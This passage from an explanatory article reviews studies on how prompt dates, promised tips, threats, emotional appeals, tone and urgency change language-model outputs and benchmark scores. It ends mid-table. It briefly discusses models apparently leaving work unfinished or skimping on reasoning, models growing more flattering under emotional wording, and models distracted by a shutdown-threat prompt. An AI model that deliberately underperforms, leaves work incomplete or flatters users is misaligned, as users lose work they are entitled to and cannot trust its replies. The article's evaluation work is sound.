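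Three years later, *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reported a much larger experiment on dates, using six models with downloadable weights and between 3 and 24 billion parameters. Each model comes with a chat template, code that arranges the system prompt and the user's message into the model's input. Many templates insert a date, and most of those take it from the computer's clock, so the same benchmark question produces a different input every day.

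The researchers used 96 questions from each of four benchmarks:

- MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions (they took four subjects, mostly astronomy, anatomy and abstract algebra).
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
- IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions such as "no commas".
- HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions.

The researchers ran every question under nine dates, a baseline in June or July 2026 and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026. None of the correct answers depended on the date. The models used greedy decoding, and only the date changed between runs. When the researchers repeated the baseline date, every reply was identical, character for character, so any difference between two dates had to come from the date. Lynch had needed hundreds of replies to separate the effect of the month from random variation.

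For each of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, Zahran and colleagues compared all 36 pairs of dates. In the median combination, the answers to 6.6 percent of questions flipped between right and wrong, but the overall score moved by only 2.3 percentage points because most of the flips cancelled out. On a 96-question test, that is roughly four answers going from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, flipped on 20.5 percent of the Python tasks while its score moved by 3.5 points.

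Averages over the four benchmarks show how much the models differed:

| Model | Flips between two random dates | Flips between consecutive days | Answers with any change in text | Average change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 68% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 68% | 12% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 68% | 27% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 69% | 11% |
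| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 38% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 81% | 17% |

Some of the flips came from a single error. One question asked for the solutions of x² + 1 = 0 in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 equals 0. When the date in the prompt was 10 February 2025, Llama-3.2-3B calculated 1² + 1 as 2, treated 2 as different from 0 and answered that there was no solution. When the date was 12 February 2025, it wrote 0 and gave the correct answer, x = 1.

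A date can have this effect even if its meaning plays no role. Under greedy decoding, a slight change in the token scores changes the choice of token only where two tokens are nearly tied, but a long answer may contain many near-ties. Once a different token is chosen, the model continues from different text.

Changing the date by a single day flipped a median of 4.3 percent of questions. Changing only the batch size, the number of questions the computer processes together, flipped 4.2 percent, even though it alters only the rounding in the calculations. For the four models other than the Llamas, consecutive days also caused about as many flips as dates months or years apart. If those models had been responding to the season, distant dates should have made more difference than neighbouring ones.

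Some pairs of dates did produce large differences in score. Zahran and colleagues added the six dates that most affected each model's output on each benchmark, then compared the two dates with the most different scores. The median gap in accuracy was 6.2 points. The largest was 24 points, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on IFEval, where it scored 49.0 percent under one date and 72.9 percent under another. With the prompt dated 2 February 2024, which lowered its score most against the baseline, the model failed to reach a final answer before the token limit in 42 of 96 replies, up from 28.

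### December and January

Even the steadiest model's answers changed in length by an average of 5 percent, but this doesn't support Lynch's 5 percent figure, which was a difference between average lengths. The researchers took the difference in word count between two answers to the same question, ignoring its direction, divided it by the mean of the two counts, and averaged the results. If one answer grows by 20 percent and another shrinks by 20 percent, this measure gives about 20 percent although the average length is the same.

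The study contains some evidence about months. For every real date from 2024 to 2026, the researchers measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those under the baseline date. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible tokens, where P is a token's probability under the baseline date and Q is its probability under the other date. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They averaged the divergence over the positions in the answer, giving early tokens more weight.

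The month mattered most for the two Llama models. January dates moved Llama-3.2-3B's output 5.0 times as far as its median date did, and December dates moved it 2.1 times as far. For Mistral's model and gpt-oss-20B, the year mattered more than the month, and for SmolLM3, no part of the date stood out. One might expect a tendency learned from human text about winter to appear in more than one model family.

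Winter is only one possible explanation for the Llama pattern. The baseline date for these models was 14 July, and January is the month farthest from July. Their templates also give December 2023 as the end of their training knowledge, so December and January are the months closest to a date already in the prompt. Zahran and colleagues note that they could not separate these explanations without a second baseline.

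A large shift in the probabilities also need not make the answers worse. Of the 48 dates that shifted the Llama models' output most, 40 fell in mid-December or mid-January, and none of the 48 lowered a score by a statistically significant amount. The result closest to a winter slump came from Llama-3.2-3B, which lost 6.2 points on MMLU when the prompt gave the date as 15 December 2024. Eight answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time. On the Python tasks, where the hypothesis would predict lower-effort work, the same model scored one point higher with the date 18 December 2024 than with the July baseline.

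The experiment therefore shows that the models were sensitive to the date, but it doesn't support the idea of seasonal laziness. It didn't include GPT-4 Turbo, so it can't rule that idea out for that model. With 96 questions per benchmark, it could also have missed small losses. Most of its tasks were short, and a model can omit little from a multiple-choice answer. GPT-4 Turbo had rarely left placeholders in small exercises, so a test like this one might miss a real seasonal effect on long programs.

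Zahran and colleagues also leave open whether the date is special. They changed only the date and the line about training knowledge in the system prompt, and another harmless phrase might have flipped as many answers. They chose the date because it changes every day without anyone deciding to change it.

### Fixing the date

Few testers control for the date. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation stacks, the software that runs benchmarks. None fixed the date at a chosen value by default. Some saved the full prompt, but usually only if the tester asked. The researchers also found 16 conference papers whose experiments used prompt templates that insert the date. Ten reported the temperature or the use of greedy decoding, and 13 reported the type of graphics processor, but none reported the date in the prompt.

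The date of a run does not always match the date in the prompt. In one public leaderboard's records, a run of Llama-3.2-3B on 27 September 2024 used prompts dated 26 July 2024, the template's fallback date. IBM's Granite and Mistral's model receive a date only when the developer supplies no system prompt. When a company applies the template on its own servers, an outside tester may be unable to see or set the date.

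Testers who run a model themselves can easily avoid this variation by fixing the date and the rest of the set-up. In the study, the replies were then identical on every rerun. Zahran and colleagues recommend publishing the chosen date with the result, because a different fixed date could give a different score.

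## Promised tips and threats

In late November 2023 Theia Vogel, a programmer who posts on X as thebes, joked about ChatGPT asking her for a tip. Another user wondered whether a tip would improve the model's work. Vogel tried it and reported on 1 December that it did. The tip was only a sentence in the prompt, since ChatGPT cannot take money. Vogel is also the user who said she had reproduced Rob Lynch's finding about December.

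### Five replies per prompt

Vogel asked for PyTorch code for a simple convnet, a neural network for images. She sent the request alone and with each of three additions, which Mauran quotes in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*: "I won't tip, by the way", or a promise of $20 or $200 "for a perfect solution!" She averaged the lengths of five replies to each version. According to Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses*, compared with replies to the request alone, replies were 2 percent shorter when she refused to tip, 6 percent longer when she promised $20 and 11 percent longer when she promised $200.

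Vogel told Mauran that she would have expected some effect in a model trained only on web text, because tips probably go with longer answers in places like bitcoin forums. She was surprised that the later training on human ratings had not removed the effect. Her explanation is plausible, but five replies per prompt are too few to show that promising a tip had any effect.

The coverage doesn't include a figure for how much the reply lengths varied. As a rough guide, Lynch's GPT-4 Turbo replies had a standard deviation of about 15 percent of their average length. If Vogel's varied as much, the difference between two averages of five replies would have a standard error of 15 × √(2/5), or about 9.5 percentage points. A gap of 11 percent or more would then occur by chance about a quarter of the time, and her data would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from 11 percent shorter to 33 percent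 longer. She would have needed about 30 replies per prompt for an 80 percent chance of detecting an 11 percent difference, and about 100 for a 6 percent difference.

The four averages fell in the order one would expect, with the refusal to tip lowest and the biggest tip highest. Chance alone would produce that order 1 time in 24. The result was a good reason to run a larger test, ideally with more than one request.

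### Longer, more complete, more correct

Vogel measured only the length of ChatGPT's responses, but Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* presented her finding as a claim about accuracy. The article reports that the extra length came from more detail, not from remarks about the tip. ChatGPT mentioned the tip only when she brought it up, and then declined it.

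A reply can get longer without becoming more complete, and a complete reply can still be wrong. In the bank-statement example, the model could return the same 40 lines with a page of advice on how to write the rest, which would make the reply longer but just as incomplete. It could also return all 200 lines but put rent under groceries, so the program would be complete but wrong. In Mauran's own trial, ChatGPT gave one top-ten list of the best films of 2023 without a tip and two when promised one. The second list made the reply longer but not more complete, because the untipped reply had left nothing out.

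In February 2024 a blogger tested whether tips and threats helped GPT-3.5 Turbo write stories of exactly 200 characters. The prompts promised one of nine rewards, from a $500 tip to world peace, or threatened one of nine penalties, from a $500 fine to death. Each prompt produced 100 stories. The error was the square of the distance from 200 characters, so a 250-character story scored 2,500, a 300-character story scored 10,000, and a few very long stories could dominate a prompt's average. Some prompts came closer to the target than a request with no tip or threat, but for most of them the difference in lengths was not statistically significant.

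The blogger also tested all 100 combinations of a reward (or none) and a penalty (or none) with 30 stories each, then retested the best six with 200 stories each. The best combination promised true love and threatened the loss of all friends. In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote a short news article for each combination and then rated the writing. The ratings showed no pattern, and one of the highest-rated articles came from a prompt with neither a reward nor a penalty. The blogger called the results inconclusive. They also have little bearing on unfinished work, because the model's usual mistake in the first experiment was to write too much.

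### The tipping rule

Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023) soon recommended tipping in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need*, which proposed 26 rules for writing prompts. Rule 6 was to add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!" and rule 10 was to include the phrase "You will be penalized". They tested each rule on 20 questions with seven models, generating one reply with the rule and one without, and people compared the two replies.

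Search Engine Journal reported a 45 percent improvement for the tipping rule, based on one of the paper's charts. The paper defines its quality score as a percentage increase in response quality. But it also says that the top-scoring rule improved the replies to every question, which suggests that the score is the share of questions with a better reply. If so, 45 percent means 9 questions out of 20.

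A score of nine out of 20 may reflect no improvement, because replies to the same prompt vary and a second reply to the unchanged prompt would also beat the first on some questions. A useless rule would score about 50 percent if the raters always had to pick a winner, and less if they could declare a tie. The paper does not compare two replies to the same prompt, which would show how much less. It also does not describe hiding from the raters which prompt had produced which reply.

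Some of the rewritten prompts changed more than the rule required. In one published example, the original prompt was a request for a short paragraph on climate change. The new version added a request for "differing viewpoints", and the second reply is longer because the user asked for more. The paper's example of the tipping rule also applies another rule, about explaining things simply. Bsharat and colleagues acknowledge that they used few questions and that other raters might judge differently. Their study is weak evidence that tips improve replies, and even weaker evidence that tips make replies more complete, because it didn't count missing parts.

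### Tests with a right answer

Vogel's post also prompted a test with far more data. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, gave four models 11 tasks, nearly all of which asked for a label, such as whether a film review was positive or a sentence grammatical. Each percentage below covers 11,000 answers:

| Sentence added | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
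|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 tip | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 tip | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

Promised tips raised the smallest model's accuracy by up to 11 points, lowered the 70B model's by up to 8 and hardly changed ChatGPT's. In all three Llama models, promising $1000 gave worse results than promising $1. A bigger tip should not make the answers worse if tips work as an incentive, so the pattern looks more like sensitivity to irrelevant text, which is how Salinas and Morstatter interpret it.

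Threats attracted new attention when Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, remarked that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Ethan Mollick, who had compared old and new ChatGPT sessions in 2023, tested this claim with three co-authors. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, used nine versions of each prompt:

- the question with nothing added
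- a $1000 tip for a correct answer
- a trillion-dollar tip
- a threat to punch the model
- a threat to kick a puppy
- a threat to report the model to HR
- an email announcing that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it was right in 100 trials out of 100
- a statement that the answer was very important to the user's career
- a story in which the model is an expert who needs money for their mother's cancer treatment, whose predecessor was killed for not checking their work, and who will earn $1 billion for doing the task fully

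They ran the prompts on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with doctorates in the field score 65 percent. They also took 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. The five models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, at a temperature of 1. That gives 4,950 answers per model and prompt on GPQA, and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

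The average effect was close to zero. Testing eight additions on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain question on each benchmark. Five were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, while chance alone would produce about two on each. Nine of the 15 significant results came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. All of a model's comparisons on a benchmark share the same baseline, so an unusually high or low baseline can make several of them significant at once.

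Only two effects stood out. The shutdown email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro, because the models discussed the email instead of answering the question. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by almost 10 points. That prompt contains a payment, a death threat, an expert role and a request to do the task fully, so the gain can't be attributed to the payment. None of the other four models showed a similar gain.

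Scores on single questions moved much more, by as much as 36 points up and 28 down on GPQA, and 28 up and 35 down on MMLU-Pro. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a prompt can unpredictably help or hurt on a given question. However, chance could explain much of this. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 answers will differ by 36 points or more in between 1% and 2% of comparisons, even when the prompts are identical. The GPQA test involved 7,920 such comparisons (198 questions, eight additions and five models). Many of the questions would have been too easy or too hard for scores to swing that far, but some large swings were bound to appear. The researchers could have tested which were real by rerunning the most extreme questions with the same prompts.

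A working paper from the University of Bergamo tested payment on newer models. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, borrowed eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work for money:

- adding three numbers
- finding two numbers in a grid that sum to 10
- decoding letters
- continuing a number sequence
- copying distorted text
- copying a string of symbols
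- counting the zeros in a table
- solving a small Sudoku

The researchers gave each task 20 times to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One prompt offered $0.50 per correct answer, and another said there was no payment. Two more repeated these conditions but also told the model it was a human participant. A control prompt mentioned neither payment nor being human.

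Average accuracy was 68.6 percent with payment and 68.1 percent without. When the model was told it was human, both figures were 68.6 percent. The control scored 68.5 percent. Accuracy on Sudoku, which requires the most work of the eight tasks, rose by 4.1 points with payment under the ordinary prompt but fell by 1.7 points with payment when the model was told it was human.

Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that models have "no effort margin to adjust", because every request triggers a fixed computation. The computation is roughly fixed for each token, but a model can write more or less reasoning before it answers, and the researchers themselves set reasoning effort to high wherever that setting was available. They also capped reasoning and answer together at 2,048 tokens and counted any reply that exceeded the cap as wrong. Six OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and o3, scored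 zero on both Sudoku and counting zeros in the control condition, possibly because they ran out of tokens. If so, reasoning for longer in response to payment could not have raised their scores.

These results are good evidence against using tips or threats to get more correct answers from recent models. They are much weaker evidence about whether tips or threats reduce unfinished work, because a model has almost nothing to leave out when the whole answer is a letter, a label or a number. It could still skimp on the reasoning before the answer, as GPT-4 did in the prime-number test of 2023, but it can't leave a GPQA answer half finished the way it can leave out half the functions in a program. A tip could make long replies more complete without affecting any of these scores.

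### Longer tasks in 2026

Three studies from 2026 used tasks that leave more room for omissions. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) based coding prompts on eight ways people influence each other at work, including exchange (offering something in return) and pressure (demands and threats). Five open-weight models produced more than 123,000 solutions to programming problems and nearly 57,000 repairs to real software projects. Pressure was associated with less correct and less secure code. This is evidence against using threats to prevent placeholders, since a missing function usually makes code fail its tests. But the tests don't show whether a failed program was unfinished or just wrong.

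In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues came closer to measuring completeness. They put short prefixes before 1,305 tasks, such as programming, summaries and creative writing, and ran them on five models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another language model rated the replies from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including completion. A promised $1000 reward had mixed effects across models. A threatened loss of money consistently produced longer replies, and in every model but Llama 3.1 it raised the ratings for effort and overall performance more than the reward did.

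That is the best support so far for Vogel's original observation, although it comes from a threatened loss, not a tip. It doesn't show that the replies were more complete, because for these prefixes Nahum and colleagues report the effort rating and an average of all seven qualities, which mixes completion with creativity, relevance and others. A model acting as judge may also mistake length for effort. The clearest effects came from prefixes that called the task meaningless or futile, which made replies shorter and worse. The futility prefix included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try hard.

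The third study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), compared promised outcomes with a plain request for good work. Zhou and Ackerman first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the calculation. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, as entries in a competition. They promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models compared pairs of entries without seeing the promise.

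Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, with a 95 percent interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so the promise made no detectable difference. They also did no better than entries written with no outcome promised. When the researchers instead added a passage stressing the competition's importance and the need to do well, the resulting entries won 76.8 percent of the time. These entries were also longer, by about 17 words for essays and 66 for the failure reports.

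The second result makes the first more informative, because it shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. The promise apparently needed to come with a request for better work. Vogel's sentence about "a perfect solution" includes both a payment and a standard, so even a real effect might have come from the word "perfect" rather than the tip. However, Zhou and Ackerman promised donations, not payments to the model, and their judges compared quality without counting missing parts.

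### A test of completeness

Testing whether a promised tip makes long responses more complete would require tasks with parts that software can count, such as writing a program with 20 named functions or a list of 100 dated entries. Paul Gauthier's refactoring tasks for Aider would also work if the prompt offered a tip without the other appeals he included.

To test whether a tip helps, the researcher should use requests that the model finishes on some attempts but not others. If the model always finishes a request, a tip can't help, and if it never does, the cause may be inability. The researcher should use one batch of replies to choose the requests and a new batch to measure the tip's effect. Otherwise, requests on which the model happened to do badly the first time would seem to improve even without a tip.

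Each request would go out in at least five versions:

- the plain request
- the request with a tip
- the request with a threat
- the request with an irrelevant sentence of the same length
- the request with a direct instruction to write every part in full

The irrelevant sentence would show how much any added text changes the reply, and the direct instruction would show how much improvement is possible. The date in the prompt should stay fixed, and the token limit should be high enough that no reply reaches it. The software would record each reply's length, the share of parts present and the share that pass their tests.

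The number of requests matters more than the number of replies to each. Suppose the model finishes half the time and a tip raises this by 10 points on average, but the true effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of 15 points. With k requests and n replies per version, the standard error of the average effect is √((0.15² + 0.5/n)/k). A thousand replies per version give a standard error of 2.7 points and about a 96 percent chance of detecting the effect if they are spread over 100 requests, but a standard error of 5.2 points and less than a 50 percent chance if they are spread over only 10.

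If the tip made responses longer but did not raise the share of requested parts they contained, Vogel would be right about length, but the tip would not help someone who needs the missing functions. If the tip and the irrelevant sentence raised that share equally, the promise of money would not explain the increase.

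## Emotional appeals and urgency

An emotional appeal mentions the user's feelings or circumstances, or offers encouragement, whereas a tip or a threat attaches a consequence to the model's answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known set of emotional appeals in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They added short sentences to the end of ordinary prompts, a method they called EmotionPrompt, and reported that it raised scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of difficult tasks, by 115 percent.

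### The eleven sentences

Li and colleagues based their additions on psychological research into how social pressure and encouragement affect people. They tested eleven:

- a request for a confidence score between 0 and 1
- "This is very important to my career."
- "You'd better be sure."
- "Are you sure?"
- a question about whether this is the final answer, with a suggestion to take another look
- a combination of the confidence score, the career appeal and a call for thorough analysis
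- the "final answer" question followed by "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence"
- advice to treat challenges as opportunities for growth
- advice to stay focused on one's goals
- "Take pride in your work and give it your best."
- a reminder that progress comes one step at a time

Not all of these prompts are emotional. Requesting a confidence score is ordinary, and the paper's example of the combined prompt also includes a request for the model to explain its main reasons. The combined prompt did best on BIG-Bench, where the request for reasons may have helped more than the mention of a career.

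The researchers tested the sentences on six models: Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used 21 tasks from BIG-Bench and 24 simpler ones from Instruction Induction, and reported an 8 percent gain on the simpler tasks.

### Where the 115 percent came from

On the BIG-Bench scale used in the study, 0 is the score for random guessing and 100 is the score of human experts. Li and colleagues added their sentences both to prompts that people had written and to prompts that a program called APE had generated. The average scores of the six models were:

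| Original prompt | Nothing added | Average of the eleven sentences | Best of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| Generated by APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

A relative gain is the increase divided by the starting score. With the best sentence, the gain is 1.76/10.16, or 17 percent, for the human-written prompts and 5.08/2.39, or 213 percent, for the generated ones. The mean of the two gains is 115 percent. The same calculation on the Instruction Induction scores gives the reported 8 percent.

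Most of the headline figure therefore comes from prompts with which the models did barely better than guessing. An increase of about 5 points on a 100-point scale is a relative gain of 213 percent from a start of 2.39, but only 6 percent from a start of 80. Percentage gains are especially misleading when the starting score is close to zero. Llama 2 scored 0.06 with the human-written prompts and averaged 1.56 with the added sentences, a gain of 2,500 percent that still left it near chance. With the generated prompts it started at −0.16, so a percentage gain is meaningless.

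Averaging the two percentages inflates the result further, because it gives the weak prompts' 213 percent as much weight as the better prompts' 17 percent. Averaging the scores first gives a rise from 6.3 to 9.7, or 55 percent.

Li and colleagues describe the improvement from EmotionPrompt as consistent across all the models, but their scores include exceptions. Flan-T5 scored 4.66 on BIG-Bench with the plain human-written prompts and 4.00 with the best of the eleven sentences. To explain why EmotionPrompt works, they measured how much each word of the prompt contributed to the output of this same model, and found large contributions from words such as "confidence" and "success". Since the sentences did little to improve Flan-T5's scores, the measurement doesn't explain the gains in the other models.

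### The best of eleven

The headline figure also depends on choosing the best sentence after seeing the results. Suppose a tester tries eleven sentences that have no effect on a model that gets half of all questions right, using 100 questions for each sentence. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of eleven independent scores is on average about 1.6 standard errors above the true value, which is 8 points here, so the tester would typically report an improvement from 50 to about 58 percent. With 1,000 questions per sentence, the expected false gain would be about 2.5 points.

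Testers usually give every variant the same questions. A hard question is then hard for all of them, so their scores rise and fall together and the best one stands out less. If the correlation between the variants' scores is r, the expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the 8 points to 4. But even with shared questions, a plain prompt competing against eleven equally good variants would come first only one time in twelve.

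In Li and colleagues' BIG-Bench results for human-written prompts, the average sentence added 0.45 points and the best added 1.76, so about three quarters of the reported gain came from choosing the best sentence. Some of that could be real, since one sentence may suit a model better than another. However, the career appeal did best on Instruction Induction and poorly on BIG-Bench, as one would expect if the ranking were largely luck. The International Network recommends choosing prompts on one set of questions and measuring their effect on another. Doing that here would have removed the part of the gain that was due to luck.

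### The 2024 replication

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, objected to the choice of the best sentence and recalculated the gain from the average of all eleven. They got 4.42 percent on BIG-Bench and 2.58 percent across both sets of tasks.

Both of their figures match the results for human-written prompts alone. With the generated prompts, adding an emotional sentence more than doubled the BIG-Bench score on average, from 2.39 to 5.20. The correction thus leaves out the results most favourable to EmotionPrompt, although the gain was less than 3 points on a 100-point scale and may mean only that extra text can help a poor prompt.

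Vaugrante and colleagues also ran a new test in June 2024 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models. They picked 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks and checked all 750 by hand, because many benchmark questions contain errors. They added one of the original sentences, chosen at random, to each question. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to respond to it instead of solving the problem.

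Accuracy rose by 1 percent, which was not statistically significant (p = .74). The largest gain for any model on any benchmark was 8.7 percent, for the smaller Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA, and it was not significant either (p = .16).

The new test is good evidence against large gains, but it could have missed small ones. For a single model that gets 80 percent of 750 questions right, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 2 points if the two sets of answers are independent. A true gain of 2 points would usually go unnoticed. Because the sentences were chosen at random, the test measures the effect of a typical one, and a single effective sentence among ten useless ones would barely change the average. But a user who copies a sentence from the list without testing it can expect about the typical effect.

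### Fear, joy and anger

Later studies tried a wider range of emotions on newer models. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and general reasoning. In most cases, the accuracy of their three main models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, hardly changed. Accuracy varied most on questions about social situations, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

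Changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference on medical questions. Sentences written by human volunteers gave much the same results as sentences generated by GPT-4o. In tests of four models on school mathematics, no emotional sentence placed before the question changed a score by more than 1.8 points. Paraphrasing the question lowered scores by as much as 7.8 points, though a paraphrase can also make a problem harder to understand.

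Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the best emotion depends on the question. They ran each training question with all six emotions, recorded which led to correct answers, and used these records to train a small network, EmotionRL, to pick an emotion based on a question's content. On new questions from five benchmarks, its choices consistently matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions and gave modest gains over the plain question. Because the network learned from separate questions, this result cannot be explained by choosing the luckiest emotion after seeing the results.

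It's less clear that emotion was responsible. Changing the date in the prompt also turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, so a network might improve results just as much by learning to choose among six irrelevant sentences. Repeating the experiment with neutral sentences would show whether emotion was responsible.

A smaller study, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity on GPT-4o mini. The researchers wrote 17 emotional additions of varying intensity and had the model generate 415 more. Average accuracy on factual questions changed by between −0.1 and +2.2 percent. Comparison scores without emotional text ranged from 89 to 93 percent, a wider spread than the average change from any emotion. The study has no significance tests.

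Patel and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They asked for feedback on arguments, mathematics and poems, with and without added emotional text, and had GPT-4o mini judge which reply was more positive. With encouragement written by the model, the encouraged reply was more positive in 73 percent of comparisons on mathematics. With human-written encouragement on poems, it was more positive in only 39 percent. When the model had written expressions of insecurity, the reply to the emotional version was more positive in 22 to 27 percent of comparisons, depending on the kind of work. GPT-4o mini generated most of the emotional text, answered the requests and judged the replies, so the results may be weak evidence about other models. They suggest that emotional wording can change how favourable a reply sounds without making it more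 accurate.

### Politeness and rudeness

The most surprising result about tone came from a very small test. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, from "Would you be so kind" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 80.8 percent with the very polite wording and 84.8 percent with the very rude wording. The reported p-value was 0.0 after rounding.

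A four-point difference on a 50-question test is two questions. The tiny p-value reflects how stable the answers were over the ten runs. Treating it as evidence about rudeness in general is the fixed-effect fallacy that Ball and colleagues described. If rudeness fixes two questions and spoils none, two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test on the same questions in February 2026 for a follow-up, also titled *Mind Your Tone*, and the result did not hold. GPT-4o scored 82.2 percent with very polite wording and 82.6 percent with very rude wording, so the gap shrank from 4 points to 0.4. The neutral wording, which had been in the middle, scored lowest.

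The follow-up also used 570 questions from MMLU, with flattery and death threats as two additional tones. The gap between the best and worst tones was small for two models and large for the other two:

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattery | Threat | Gap between best and worst tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% | 2.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% | 1.3 points |
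| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% | 11.1 points |

Among the two sensitive models, flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by 10 points and threats lowered GPT-5-nano's by 11, while no tone raised either model's score more than about 2 points above the neutral wording. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may determine how much reasoning a model does before it answers. They noticed that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40 percent between tones, but they call the explanation speculative.

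Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tried the polite and rude phrases from the 50-question test on 1,446 questions in six subjects, using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The models scored lower with very rude prompts than with neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, and higher in only five. Most differences were small, and only 4 of all 54 comparisons between tones were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about three. Cai and colleagues calculated uncertainty across questions, which the original politeness study did not, so their results are a better guide to untested questions.

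### Deadlines and hurry

Someone who needs a finished program might also mention a deadline. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this directly. They gave six open-weight models 2,017 questions, with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." Both versions of the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Urgency generally made replies shorter, by an average of 10.6 percent on commonsense questions, 8.4 percent on school mathematics and 5.5 percent on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond. Accuracy on the two easier sets changed by less than 1 point. On GPQA, no model did worse and three gained about 3 to 4 points. Four points on GPQA is about eight questions, so the gains could easily be due to chance.

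The example sentence also asked for a quick answer. The models may have treated "quick" as "brief", a possibility that Wang and colleagues raise. Shorter reasoning did no harm when the answer was a letter or a number, but in a request for a long program, the same sentence might encourage the omissions the user wanted to prevent.

In another of their experiments, a model had to find a bomb on a grid while its reasoning used up simulated time. For example, 500 tokens took 5 seconds. Llama 3.3-70B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote less at each step as time ran out. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that negotiating models closed more deals when every turn included a reminder that the deadline was approaching than when it included a numerical countdown. Both experiments show that models respond to time pressure, but neither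 measured whether a long piece of work was complete.

The best evidence that pressure can improve code comes from Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. They gave five OpenAI models 164 short Python problems under 27 combinations of output format, assigned role and urgency. The moderate level of urgency stressed the importance of the task and asked for thoroughness and accuracy. The extreme level described a production outage and put the user's job at stake. The averages over all formats and roles were:

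| Model | No urgency | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
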